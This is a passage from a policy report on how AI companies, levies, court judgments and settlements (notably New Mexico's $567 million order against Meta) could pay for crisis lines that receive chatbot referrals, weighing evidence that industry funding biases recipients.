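New Zealand has the least trouble with levy money replacing other funding, because the levy is its gambling strategy's only source of money. The services therefore depend on it completely. According to the impact statement, without the levy the government would probably cut their funding or drop some of them. Crisis lines in America have several funders, so they are less likely to lose all their funding at once, but each funder can treat another's contribution as a reason to give less.

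New Zealand's open hearings revealed a lack of evidence but did not fix it. The Gambling Act has required the strategy to include evaluation since 2003, and the levy has provided money for it. But the health ministry did not award the contract for the first evaluation of the whole strategy until December 2025, according to Australian Tenders' *Impact Evaluation for the Strategy to Prevent and Minimise Gambling Harm* (2025). The Act set no deadline for the ministry to publish results, and the budget was renewed every three years without them.

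## What do AI companies give voluntarily, and does industry money bias its recipients?

AI developers give crisis lines very little. Google has promised them $30 million over three years, and no other developer appears to have announced a similar gift. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly paid for research on how chatbots affect people. Industry funding tends to make medical research more favourable to the sponsor. There is much less evidence on whether such funding changes how a service treats people, and apparently none from crisis lines.

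### What the companies give

Google announced its gift in April 2026. In *An update on our mental health work*, Google executives Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) wrote that the money would help hotlines around the world expand, but they did not name any. The same announcement included $4 million for ReflexAI, whose software trains crisis workers through simulated conversations. Google will build its Gemini model into that software and lend employees to improve it free of charge.

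It is unclear whether the $4 million is part of the $30 million. If it is, less than $9 million a year is left for everything else. The software may also do little for crisis lines at first, because the priority partners Google named for this stage are education organisations.

Cash is usually more useful to a crisis line than software or a donor's staff time. It can pay for a counsellor on a Saturday night, while a training simulator helps only if the line has people to train. The line also has to maintain whatever the donor's engineers built after they leave. Some cash gifts must also be spent on technology. In 2019 Google gave $1.5 million to the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ young people, to build machine learning into its crisis services, according to the charity's *AI to Aid in Suicide Prevention Efforts for LGBTQ Youth*.

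OpenAI has committed about $9 million to research since December 2025:

- $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025)
- $5 million for studies of how AI affects people aged 13 to 17, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026)
- $2 million for a research network on AI and children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*

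The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company, gives much more, though not specifically to crisis services. In 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, some of which support veterans' mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits exploring uses of AI. One of them helps rural schools claim public money for mental health care, and says its partner schools have tripled the number of students they reach.

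The OpenAI Foundation could afford to support crisis lines, since its stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $130 billion at the end of 2025. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026), the foundation's chair, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Taylor listed curing diseases, jobs, resilience to AI and community programmes as its priorities, but did not mention crisis services.

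Anthropic is spending $5 million on independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. It has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, if its stockholders approve. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits. These donations could exceed everything else AI developers have given, but Anthropic will own the fund outright and has not promised any of the money to crisis lines.

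Other companies' contributions are smaller or harder to value. Microsoft's Xbox business raised money for Crisis Text Line by selling games and branded merchandise, according to Crisis Text Line's *Corporate Partnerships*, so some of the money came from customers. K-12 Dive reports that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, said it would set up and fund a nonprofit lab to work on the safety of AI entertainment, which is different work from answering crisis calls. Meta, then called Facebook, began letting people chat with crisis services through Messenger in 2017, which made the services easier to reach but did not pay for the extra conversations.

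AI companies also buy services for their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired ThroughLine, which maintains the helpline directory, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). None appears to have published what it pays ThroughLine, and there is no public sign that the helplines get a share.

### How large the gifts are

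Google's $30 million comes to $10 million a year. The table compares that with the income of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and with what crisis services cost. The figure for Crisis Text Line's spending comes from its *Financial Statements* (2025).

| Annual amount | Size | How long $10 million would last |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's revenue, 2024 | $350 billion | 15 minutes |
| Public budgets for 988 | about $900 million | 4 days |
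| Crisis Text Line's spending, 2024 | $34.8 million | 3½ months |
| Middle estimate of the cost of ChatGPT referrals worldwide | $36 million | 3⅓ months |

The gift is tiny for Google and small for the crisis system, but it may be substantial compared with the extra work that Gemini creates. If Gemini's referrals cost a quarter of the middle estimate for ChatGPT's, the gift would cover them. If they cost a quarter of the high estimate, it would cover only about 4 percent of the cost. The money would also have to reach the helplines that receive the calls. An equal split among the 1,600 helplines in ThroughLine's directory would give each $6,250 a year.

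OpenAI gives less to crisis services, though its product probably sends far more people to them. Its revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion. Britain's old voluntary guideline was for gambling companies to give 0.1 percent of what they kept from customers. The same share of OpenAI's revenue would have been about $13 million. OpenAI's mental health research grants that year were less than a sixth of that, and they did not pay for services.

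### What funding does to research

The best evidence of bias comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would.

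Companies may be good at choosing which products to test, but that would not explain why, as the review also found, the conclusions of industry-funded studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies. The industry's studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Bias can enter in other ways, such as when a company compares its drug with a weak dose of a rival's or leaves a disappointing trial unpublished.

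Public health information is closer to what a crisis line provides. In *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer*, Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018) found that 24 of 26 websites from organisations connected with the industry distorted or misrepresented the evidence on cancer. Some left out the link between alcohol and cancer, and others buried alcohol in a long list of other risks. Breast cancer, which even light drinking makes more likely, was among the cancers they misrepresented most often.

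That study had no comparison group, and deciding whether a sentence misleads takes judgement. A later study by the same researchers, *Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* (Lim, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2019), addressed the first problem by comparing 23 industry-funded bodies with 19 public health organisations. The industry-funded bodies were less likely to say that no amount of alcohol is safe during pregnancy. The alcohol industry had set up some of these bodies, so the results may overstate how a donation would affect an established charity.

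The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was meant to be independent of its donor. In 2017, Philip Morris International promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years, and the foundation's rules gave the company no control over its research. The World Health Organization still told governments not to work with it. Philip Morris was its only donor in 2018. That year the foundation spent about $7.6 million on communications and $6.5 million on scientific research, according to its tax return, which Legg, Peeters and colleagues (2019) studied in *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*.

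Philip Morris ended the arrangement in 2023 with a final payment, and the foundation changed its name and stopped taking tobacco money. The spending figures show that an organisation can be formally independent and still spend its money in ways that help the donor's image, though they don't show that any of the foundation's studies were wrong.

### How a donor can influence a recipient without asking

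A donor can shape a field by choosing which questions to fund. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications for its $2 million in mental health grants, and a panel of its own researchers and experts chose the winners. If the average grant was $100,000, the panel funded about 2 percent of the proposals. OpenAI reasonably wanted results that could inform its own safety work, so a study of whether AI companies should pay for crisis care would probably not have been a priority.

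Anthropic gives its grantees more protection after it has chosen them. *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026) reports that Anthropic will not veto or delay their findings and that they must disclose the funding. But the grants pay for tests of how models respond to users, so the results will not show how many users follow up on a referral, which is the biggest unknown in the cost of referrals.

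Donors also influence when research happens. OpenAI opened applications for its funding for research on teenagers on 8 September, three weeks after it began releasing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. SmarterArticles, a commentary site, praises OpenAI for favouring proposals likely to produce trustworthy findings, even ones that are bad for AI companies. But it objects that the company is funding research into effects on teenagers who already use the product.

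A recipient may censor itself to protect its funding. In 2017 the think tank New America, which had received large sums from Google and its chairman's family foundation, parted with a team that had called for tougher antitrust action against Google. The team's leader, Barry Lynn, blamed Google's displeasure. New America said Lynn had been uncooperative, and Google denied any part in the decision. But *The New York Times* published an earlier email in which New America's president had warned Lynn about endangering colleagues' funding.

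The risk of self-censorship grows with the size of the gift. If an AI company gave Crisis Text Line $400,000 a year, about 1 percent of its 2024 operating income, the charity could afford to lose the money after publishing a study the company disliked. A gift of $10 million would be much harder to replace, especially when other funding is falling. Government grants provided about 53 percent of the charity's operating income in 2024. Its spending of federal money fell from $22.1 million that year to $19.9 million in 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Crisis Text Line, Inc*.

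Donors can benefit even if the recipient changes nothing. A month before Google announced its $30 million gift, a Florida family sued the company over the death of a 36-year-old man, claiming that Gemini had coached him through suicide (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot*). Google said Gemini had referred the man to a crisis hotline several times. A partnership with people who help suicidal users is obviously useful to a company accused of failing them, though the timing does not show that the lawsuit prompted the gift, which may have taken months to plan.

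### Crisis Text Line and Loris

A crisis line can also have data that technology companies want. In 2018 Crisis Text Line created a for-profit company, Loris, to sell software that helps customer service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity gave Loris anonymised data from its conversations with people in crisis and expected a share of the profits in return. For a time the same person ran both organisations.

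The charity had a reasonable motive. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) reports that the charity wanted a lasting source of income for its free service and did not sell the data. Its terms of service disclosed that it might share data, but a teenager texting about suicide is unlikely to read them first. After press reports in January 2022, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a watchdog group, condemned the arrangement as a breach of public trust. Crisis Text Line stopped sharing data with Loris within days.

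There is no public evidence that the arrangement identified or harmed any individual texter. Critics objected that people who came for help had unknowingly supplied material for a business. Removing names also offers limited protection, because an unusual story can identify someone who has told it elsewhere.

The effect on the charity's income is hard to see. ProPublica's *Crisis Text Line Inc* shows that contributions, including government grants, fell from $49.1 million in 2020 to $9.8 million in 2021, before the story broke, then rose to $27.8 million in 2023. Donors and governments evidently did not abandon the charity, but these figures don't measure how many people decided not to text it.

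Crisis conversations are probably more valuable to technology companies now than they were in 2022. Scale AI needed experts to invent users' messages for DistressBench, while a crisis line has many real conversations that include a trained person's replies. If an AI developer offered a crisis line free software that stored those conversations, the data could be worth more than the software. A cash gift creates this problem only if the donor asks for data in return.

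Conversations can also reach AI companies without any agreement. One Crisis Text Line volunteer told Neville about pasting parts of real conversations into ChatGPT to get ideas for a reply. The charity gives volunteers approved resources, but a volunteer working from home can easily use ChatGPT as well.

### Does money bias services too?

A drug company needs a trial to favour its product, but Google has no obvious interest in what a crisis line counsellor says to a man whose marriage is ending. Most calls have nothing to do with AI, so there is little reason to expect a donation from an AI company to affect them.

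An AI company that donates to a crisis line would have a stake in a few of the line's decisions. The line might have to decide, for example, whether to publish a count of callers who say a chatbot harmed them, or support a levy on the company. Any bias is therefore more likely to appear in the line's research and campaigning than in its conversations with callers.

Studies of patient groups, which combine support for patients with campaigning, fit this expectation. *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) found four studies that compared groups' funding with their positions on controversial issues. Groups that took industry money generally supported their sponsors' interests. Companies may have chosen to fund groups that already agreed with them, so these studies cannot show that the money changed the groups' positions.

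For *Patient Advocacy Organizations, Industry Funding, and Conflicts of Interest*, Rose, Highland and colleagues (2017) surveyed American patient groups. Two-thirds took industry money, but only about 8 percent of the leaders who answered said they had felt pressure to adapt their positions to suit corporate donors. The true figure could be higher, since people may not notice or admit that a donor has influenced them.

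Small gifts may affect care when the donor sells one of the options. *Pharmaceutical Industry-Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) studied about 280,000 American doctors. Doctors who had accepted a single meal from a drug company, typically worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who had accepted none. For one antidepressant, the odds were more than twice as high. Doctors who already liked a drug may have been more willing to attend the meal, so the meals probably caused only part of the difference. A counsellor at a service funded by an AI company would face a similar choice if a caller asked whether to use a chatbot between calls.

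The source of the money can also deter people from using a service, as NHS England reported of some patients at gambling clinics. The use of AI may deter them too. Neville cites an Australian survey in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. This is a reason for caution about donated software that takes part in conversations, but it is less relevant to a simulator that callers never encounter. People who say they would avoid a service also might not do so in a crisis.

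### The cost of refusing

Refusing money also harms people. At the average cost of about $110 per contact, $1 million would pay for roughly 9,000 conversations. Suppose a crisis line that handles 300,000 contacts a year accepted the money and published the donor's name. It would still help more people if the name put off fewer than 3 percent of those who would otherwise have got in touch. A line with good reserves can be more cautious about such gifts than one that leaves texts unanswered at night.

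One possible compromise is to accept money with a firewall, meaning rules that keep donors out of decisions. Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, uses one at its Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products. The institute takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and Common Sense Media says it has complete editorial independence over the results it publishes. KRDO reports that the institute started with a budget of $20 million a year from several companies and philanthropists, so it should survive the loss of one donor more easily than the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World could have.

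Common Sense Media has criticised its donors' products, rating ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. A Google product for schools also got "high risk", and xAI's chatbot Grok got "unacceptable risk". Neither Google nor xAI is among the institute's listed funders. Four ratings are too few to show whether donors get better treatment, and Claude may deserve its better rating. But the "high risk" label for ChatGPT-5 is some evidence that an organisation can take money connected with a company and still criticise it.

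Industry money could influence a charity's policy positions as well as its ratings. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). Common Sense Media wrote the combined version and called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country. A charity may compromise with a company to get a measure passed, whether or not money is involved, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it conceded too much.

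Crisis Text Line joined the institute in August to help write standards for how AI products should handle self-harm and suicide (Crisis Text Line, 2026). It has relevant experience, and nothing in the announcement suggests that AI companies are paying it. But the standards will affect which users chatbots refer to crisis lines, so Crisis Text Line has an interest in them. A strict standard could send it more texters than it can answer, and a company that wanted a looser one could offer to pay for the counsellors.

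## Can courts and regulators already make technology companies pay for care?

Courts and regulators can already make technology companies pay for care, at least when the companies run social media. On 6 August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several territories at least $12 billion over ten years, though the agreement does not require them to spend the money on care. Both sums are far larger than any AI developer's gift to crisis lines.

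States have started suing OpenAI too. They may find it harder to show that a chatbot has harmed public health, because chatbots also seem to help some people through a crisis.

### What counts as a public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Judge Bryan Biedscheid gave an example from earlier cases in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Pollution that kills fish anyone could have caught is a public nuisance, but pollution that only stops a hundred landowners from using a stream is not, because no one else has lost anything.

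The usual remedy is abatement, which can be expensive for the defendant even though it involves no damages. In 1974, New Mexico's highest court upheld an order requiring the city of Hobbs to lay new water lines and connect households free of charge after the city's sewage contaminated the groundwater.

Biedscheid went further by making Meta pay into a fund in advance. No New Mexico court seems to have done this before, so the judge relied on cases from elsewhere. In 2017 a California appeals court approved a fund for removing lead paint, and in 2025 a federal appeals court concluded that West Virginia law would allow a similar fund in a case against opioid distributors.

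### How New Mexico won

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. Section 230, a federal law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The state therefore built its case on how Meta designed its products, according to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice.

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its apps. It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all. Judge Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim in a second trial, without a jury.

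Meta argued that its apps were private services and that it had not interfered with any public right. It compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court could order to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but could not close or force to treat illnesses that the smoke had not caused. Judge Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it to rule against Meta, finding that the pollution was psychological harm and sexual exploitation, and that it had spread beyond the apps to "families and schools, as well as hospitals and law enforcement".

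A child psychiatrist testified that children in crisis slept in emergency room hallways until a psychiatric bed opened. A former school principal described "fighting with Instagram" over harmful posts when she should have been supervising lunch. A police commander said officers needed a warrant to open about 75 percent of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation because nobody at Meta had looked at them first.

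The commander's evidence is especially persuasive because it links the workload from the extra warrants to a single decision by the company, whereas an emergency room can fill up for many reasons.

The state relied on Zachary Ward, a health science expert, to show how much harm social media had done. Ward used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded. He estimated that 21 percent of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. A survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spend more time on it. But the judge also heard about experiments in which people who cut down on social media became less lonely and depressed.

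Meta's experts said the research did not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together.

Ward's estimate covers all social media, and American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. The judge ruled that Meta did not have to be the only cause, or even the most popular app, as long as it had contributed substantially. As with the driver who hits a man with a limp, it did not matter that poverty and violence had already made many of the state's children vulnerable.

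### What the New Mexico fund covers

Almost three quarters of the money is for treatment.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million | 74.1% |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million | 15.9% |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million | 5.8% |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million | 2.6% |
| Running and evaluating the programme | $9 million | 1.6% |

Meta's $567 million is about $2,900 for each of the roughly 195,000 New Mexico teenagers who used Instagram in a month. It is slightly more than Congress gave the 988 crisis line for the whole country in fiscal 2026, although Meta's total is not a yearly budget.

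The state had sought much more, at one stage $3.7 billion, according to MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*. By June it was asking for $953 million, as Koch (2026) reported in *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*.

One of the state's experts had proposed a 15-year plan, partly because New Mexico would need years to train enough mental health staff. Biedscheid rejected such a long period because much of the money would have gone to treating harm that did not yet exist. Abatement is therefore a poor way to fund a permanent service such as a crisis line, since a judge can make a company pay only for harm that exists now or is very likely to follow.

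Biedscheid also refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the judge thought such changes could violate Meta's right to free speech, hurt its competitive position and conflict with Section 230. But for five years, the order limits how long teenagers can use the apps each month, restricts notifications and tightens controls on adults who contact children.

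The judge found that features designed to hold teenagers' attention were harming them, but left several of the best-known ones in place. So the fund may end up paying to treat harm that the apps are still causing.

Meta must also stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with children in New Mexico. A court has therefore already used a public nuisance case to restrict what chatbots can do, although these chatbots belonged to a social media company and were a small part of the case.

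Meta said it would appeal. It had argued at trial that the state was ignoring other apps, and that some of the proposed changes were impossible and could force it to leave New Mexico. If Meta wins the appeal, the state could lose some or all of the $567 million.

### Why the Meta settlement has three different totals

Meta settled with most of the other states on 26 August, during the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. News reports valued the deal at $16.7 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) gives the agreement's figures, which account for most of the difference.

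| Payment | Guaranteed | Conditional | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to 51 states and territories | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion | $16.68 billion |
| Separate claims about Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion | none | $17.14 billion |
| States' legal and investigation costs | $0.075 billion | none | $17.21 billion |

Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives $16.7 billion for the Oakland lawsuit, a figure that covers only the instalments. The states' figure of $17.1 billion matches the instalments plus the data claims, without the legal costs. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

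The 51 states and territories can count on $12.19 billion, which includes their legal costs but excludes the conditional payments.

The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year, or around 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Britain's gambling levy takes a similar share of what gambling companies keep from their customers. The instalments do not rise if teenagers spend longer on Instagram, so the states have less reason to protect Meta's business than they had to protect cigarette makers.

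### The payments that depend on Meta's rivals

The states will receive the conditional $5.02 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat also limit teenagers' daily use and block them overnight. Each rival with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe a state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments to that state, or meet a similar test across a group of states. If these conditions are not met for a state during the ten years, Meta keeps that state's share.

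New Jersey is guaranteed about $526 million and could receive another $227 million, but probably only if Google, which owns YouTube, also owes the state at least $227 million. A successful lawsuit against Google could therefore bring New Jersey twice what Google pays.

This gives the states a strong reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, promised to keep pressing other social media companies for changes (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). A month after Meta settled, TikTok agreed to time limits for teenagers in Alabama (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*), but that is far short of the nationwide change that would release all the money.

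New platforms can join the list of rivals if enough teenagers use them, but the settlement excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots. If a teenager reaches Instagram's two-hour limit and opens ChatGPT instead, the settlement doesn't cover their use of ChatGPT.

### What the states can do with the money

The agreement lists suitable uses for the money but does not require any of them. The list includes expanding 988 and text-based crisis lines for young people, along with after-school programmes, outdoor activities and phone-free schools. The main opioid settlements, by contrast, reserve most of their money for reducing the harm from opioids.

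Most of the Meta settlement money will go to states' consumer protection funds, although some states have reserved their share for mental health and media literacy, according to *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts* (Hughes, 2026). California has set aside $50 million from each of its first two payments for its attorney general to distribute as grants and consumer relief.

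States could use the settlement money to greatly expand their crisis lines. Meta's guaranteed instalments are larger than the roughly $900 million a year that federal and state budgets provide for 988. New York should receive about $79 million a year. Adding that to the $60 million it pays for 988 from its general fund would more than double its 988 budget. But a list of suitable uses would not stop the state from paying for 988 with Meta's money and withdrawing its own $60 million.

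For tax purposes, the states must report at least half of the payments as restitution and remediation, but that label does not require any state to open a clinic. American companies can generally deduct restitution and remediation payments. If Meta deducted half of the guaranteed $12.19 billion at the federal rate of 21 percent, it would save about $1.3 billion in tax.

New Mexico's judge assigned every dollar to a purpose but did not order changes to autoplay. The multistate settlement places few limits on how states spend the money, but it lets parents keep autoplay off and hides like counts from teenagers by default. Calvert reports the criticism that the First Amendment's protection of speech would have prevented the government from imposing some of these changes by law. A company can agree to changes that a court might not be able to order, so a settlement may do more to prevent harm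 even when it guarantees less money for treatment.

Shahid, a legal fellow at the campaign group Tech Justice Law, thinks the changes are still too weak. Families have to turn autoplay off themselves, and most people keep the default settings.

The settlement also leaves many claims against Meta unresolved. Families and school districts can still sue, and Hay and colleagues report that more than 1,300 districts have already sued social media companies.

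### Which lawsuits against OpenAI could pay for services

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight states did so in October, and California did in November. Whether such a case can pay for care depends largely on what the state asks for. Meta has faced every main type of outcome.

| Outcome | Example from the Meta cases | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $6 million from Meta and YouTube, awarded by a Los Angeles jury | The injured person |
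| Civil penalties | $375 million in New Mexico | The state |
| Injunction | Limits on teenagers' use | Nobody |
| Abatement fund | $567 million in New Mexico | Services for the public |
| Settlement | At least $12.19 billion for most states | Whoever the agreement names |

The Los Angeles figure comes from ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

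A state that wants OpenAI to fund a crisis line would therefore do best to bring a public nuisance claim and ask for abatement. Hay and colleagues report that states have begun to bring such claims over AI. A case that seeks only penalties and changes to ChatGPT could make the product safer without giving services any money, unless OpenAI agreed to fund them in a settlement.

A legislature can also decide in advance that penalties will fund care, as New York does in its AI companion law. But that law's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day does not rise with the number of users, so one company would have to pay it every day for more than a century to match New Mexico's $567 million. New Mexico's jury reached a much larger penalty because it based the number of violations on how many young people were affected.

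### Proving that a chatbot caused the burden

New Mexico could show that social media had harmed the public partly because so many teenagers use it. A standard formula gives the share of a problem that would disappear if nobody used a product:

*share caused = p(R − 1) ÷ [1 + p(R − 1)]*

Here, p is the share of the population that uses the product, and R is the users' risk divided by what their risk would be without it. Suppose 80 percent of teenagers use social media and it makes depression 44 percent more common among users, so R is 1.44. Social media would then account for 26 percent of teenage depression cases, which is Ward's estimate for New Mexico. These inputs are illustrative, and other combinations would give the same result.

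About a fifth of young Americans ask chatbots for mental health advice. If chatbots raised those users' risk by the same 44 percent, chatbot use would account for only about 8 percent of cases. A court might still call that a substantial contribution, but researchers would find it harder to separate from other influences on teenagers.

A state's case is even harder to make if the chatbot also helped some people. Suppose two halves of its users started with the same risk of depression, and the chatbot raised that risk by 44 percent for one half and lowered it by 44 percent for the other. The average R would be 1, and the chatbot would account for none of the population's depression, even though it had harmed many people. Hospitals would have no more patients than before. An individual who became ill could still sue, but a state would struggle to show that the chatbot had burdened the public.

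Judge Biedscheid acknowledged that Facebook and Instagram are valuable because they connect friends and help small businesses find customers. The judge treated this as a reason to avoid crippling the apps, but still made Meta pay. That was reasonable because extra sales for a small business don't help a depressed teenager. Chatbots, however, can both help and harm mental health, so a court would have to compare the benefit and the harm directly.

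A state might avoid some of these problems by challenging one feature instead of the whole product. Biedscheid wrote that, even without the statistics, Meta's methods for holding teenagers' attention would very probably have increased anxiety and depression. A state could make a similar argument about a model that encourages delusions, and point to newer models that encourage them less often as proof that the developer could have prevented it.

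Internal research would also help a case against an AI company. In 2022 Meta found that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed signs of problematic use. OpenAI's published estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users are unusually attached to ChatGPT is much less damaging, although it measures something different and covers all ages. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over unpublished studies, and any from OpenAI might look worse than its published estimate.

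Services can strengthen a case by keeping better records. New Mexico's police knew how many of Meta's reports needed a warrant. Crisis lines could give a court similar evidence if they recorded how many callers came from a chatbot and how many said the chatbot had made them worse.

### Speech, delay and bankruptcy

Section 230 may protect AI developers less than it protects social media companies. The law covers information that someone else provides, whereas ChatGPT writes its own replies. The cases Biedscheid relied on included a federal appeals court's ruling that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression.

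But if a chatbot's replies count as its developer's own expression, the First Amendment may protect them. Biedscheid largely avoided this problem by separating the design of Meta's apps from what people posted on them. That separation is harder to make when a chatbot encourages a delusion, because the harm comes from the words themselves.

Lawsuits are also slow. New Mexico waited 32 months from its complaint to the judge's order, and Meta's appeal could add years. If Florida's case against OpenAI took as long, a court would rule in about February 2029. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the models in Florida's complaint and could argue that it had already ended the nuisance. Florida could still ask for treatment for people the old models had harmed, but it would have to show that those models had caused their continuing illness.

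Some AI companies may not have the money when payment is due. Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, is in bankruptcy. A group of states has told the court it wants safety and privacy problems resolved before anyone buys the business, according to the Tennessee Attorney General (2026). If a bankrupt company owed ten times what its assets were worth and all its creditors had equal priority, a $100 million award for treatment would pay out about $10 million.

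## How could an AI levy or settlement fund avoid the known failures?

The most dependable arrangement would be a national levy on chatbots offered to the public. Each company would pay a small charge based on its number of users or its consumer revenue, which would not discourage referrals. A public body with no company representatives could spend the money. This would avoid most of the problems with tobacco, opioid and gambling payments, but legislatures could still cut their own contributions, and crisis lines might still struggle to find counsellors to hire.

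### Five ways to pay

| Route | Speed | Stability | Independence from companies | Fit to the burden | Effect on referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary grants | Months | Low, since donors can stop | Low if the gift is large | Poor, since donors choose the amount | None |
| Contracts between developers and services | Months | Fair until the contract ends | Fairly low | Good if the price reflects the staff needed | Harmful if paid per contact, none if paid for staff |
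| Levy | About two years, longer if companies sue | High | High if a public body spends it | Fair | None if charged on revenue or users |
| Settlement fund | Several years | Fixed payments that eventually end | Depends on the agreement | Good for past harm, poor for future harm | None once the amount is fixed |
| General taxation | Under a year if lawmakers agree | Depends on each budget | High | Can follow services' needs, but does not charge the companies responsible | None |

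Contracts are probably the quickest way to put more counsellors on a particular shift. Suppose OpenAI paid a text service to keep ten extra counsellors working from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. every night. At $40 an hour each, this would cost $876,000 a year. OpenAI would owe the same whether 500 or 5,000 of its users got through, so the fee would give it no reason to refer fewer. The service would have to keep everyone in one queue, or a ChatGPT user might get an answer before a teenager who found the number on a school poster. It would also need a plan in case OpenAI didn't renew the contract.

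General taxation would collect little from some AI developers because they have little or no profit to tax. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, also argues in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* that corporate income tax isn't working for large multinationals. Companies would owe a levy on revenue or users whether or not they made a profit.

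A settlement can raise a lot of money, but the company helps write the terms. Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that when Meta settled with the states in August, it announced that it would create an "independent social media research foundation" and give it data. Philip Morris International also promised that the foundation it funded would be independent, and in 2018 that foundation spent more on communications than on science. Meta's foundation may do better, but it would be easier to trust if someone other than Meta were setting it up.

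Settlement money also does little to make the product safer. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, including some from public health cases, and concluded that payments alone are unlikely to prevent future harm, especially when a company can easily absorb them. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, made a similar criticism of the Meta deal, whose payments are spread over a decade. A state that settles with a chatbot company should therefore ask for changes to the chatbot as well as money for care.

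### Which companies would pay

Several companies may share responsibility for one conversation. A developer trains a model, and a companion app may rent it and give it a name and a personality. If both companies paid the levy on all their revenue, the money the app pays the developer would be charged twice. Suppose an app takes $10 million from users and pays the developer $4 million of that. At a rate of 1 percent, the app would owe $100,000 and the developer $40,000, while a rival app with the same revenue that trained its own model would owe only $100,000.

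Charging only the company that deals with the user avoids this. But the developer, which is best placed to retrain a harmful model, then pays nothing for harm done through other companies' apps. Those companies can switch to a safer model, though a levy this small would seldom persuade them to, so safety rules would have to apply to developers directly.

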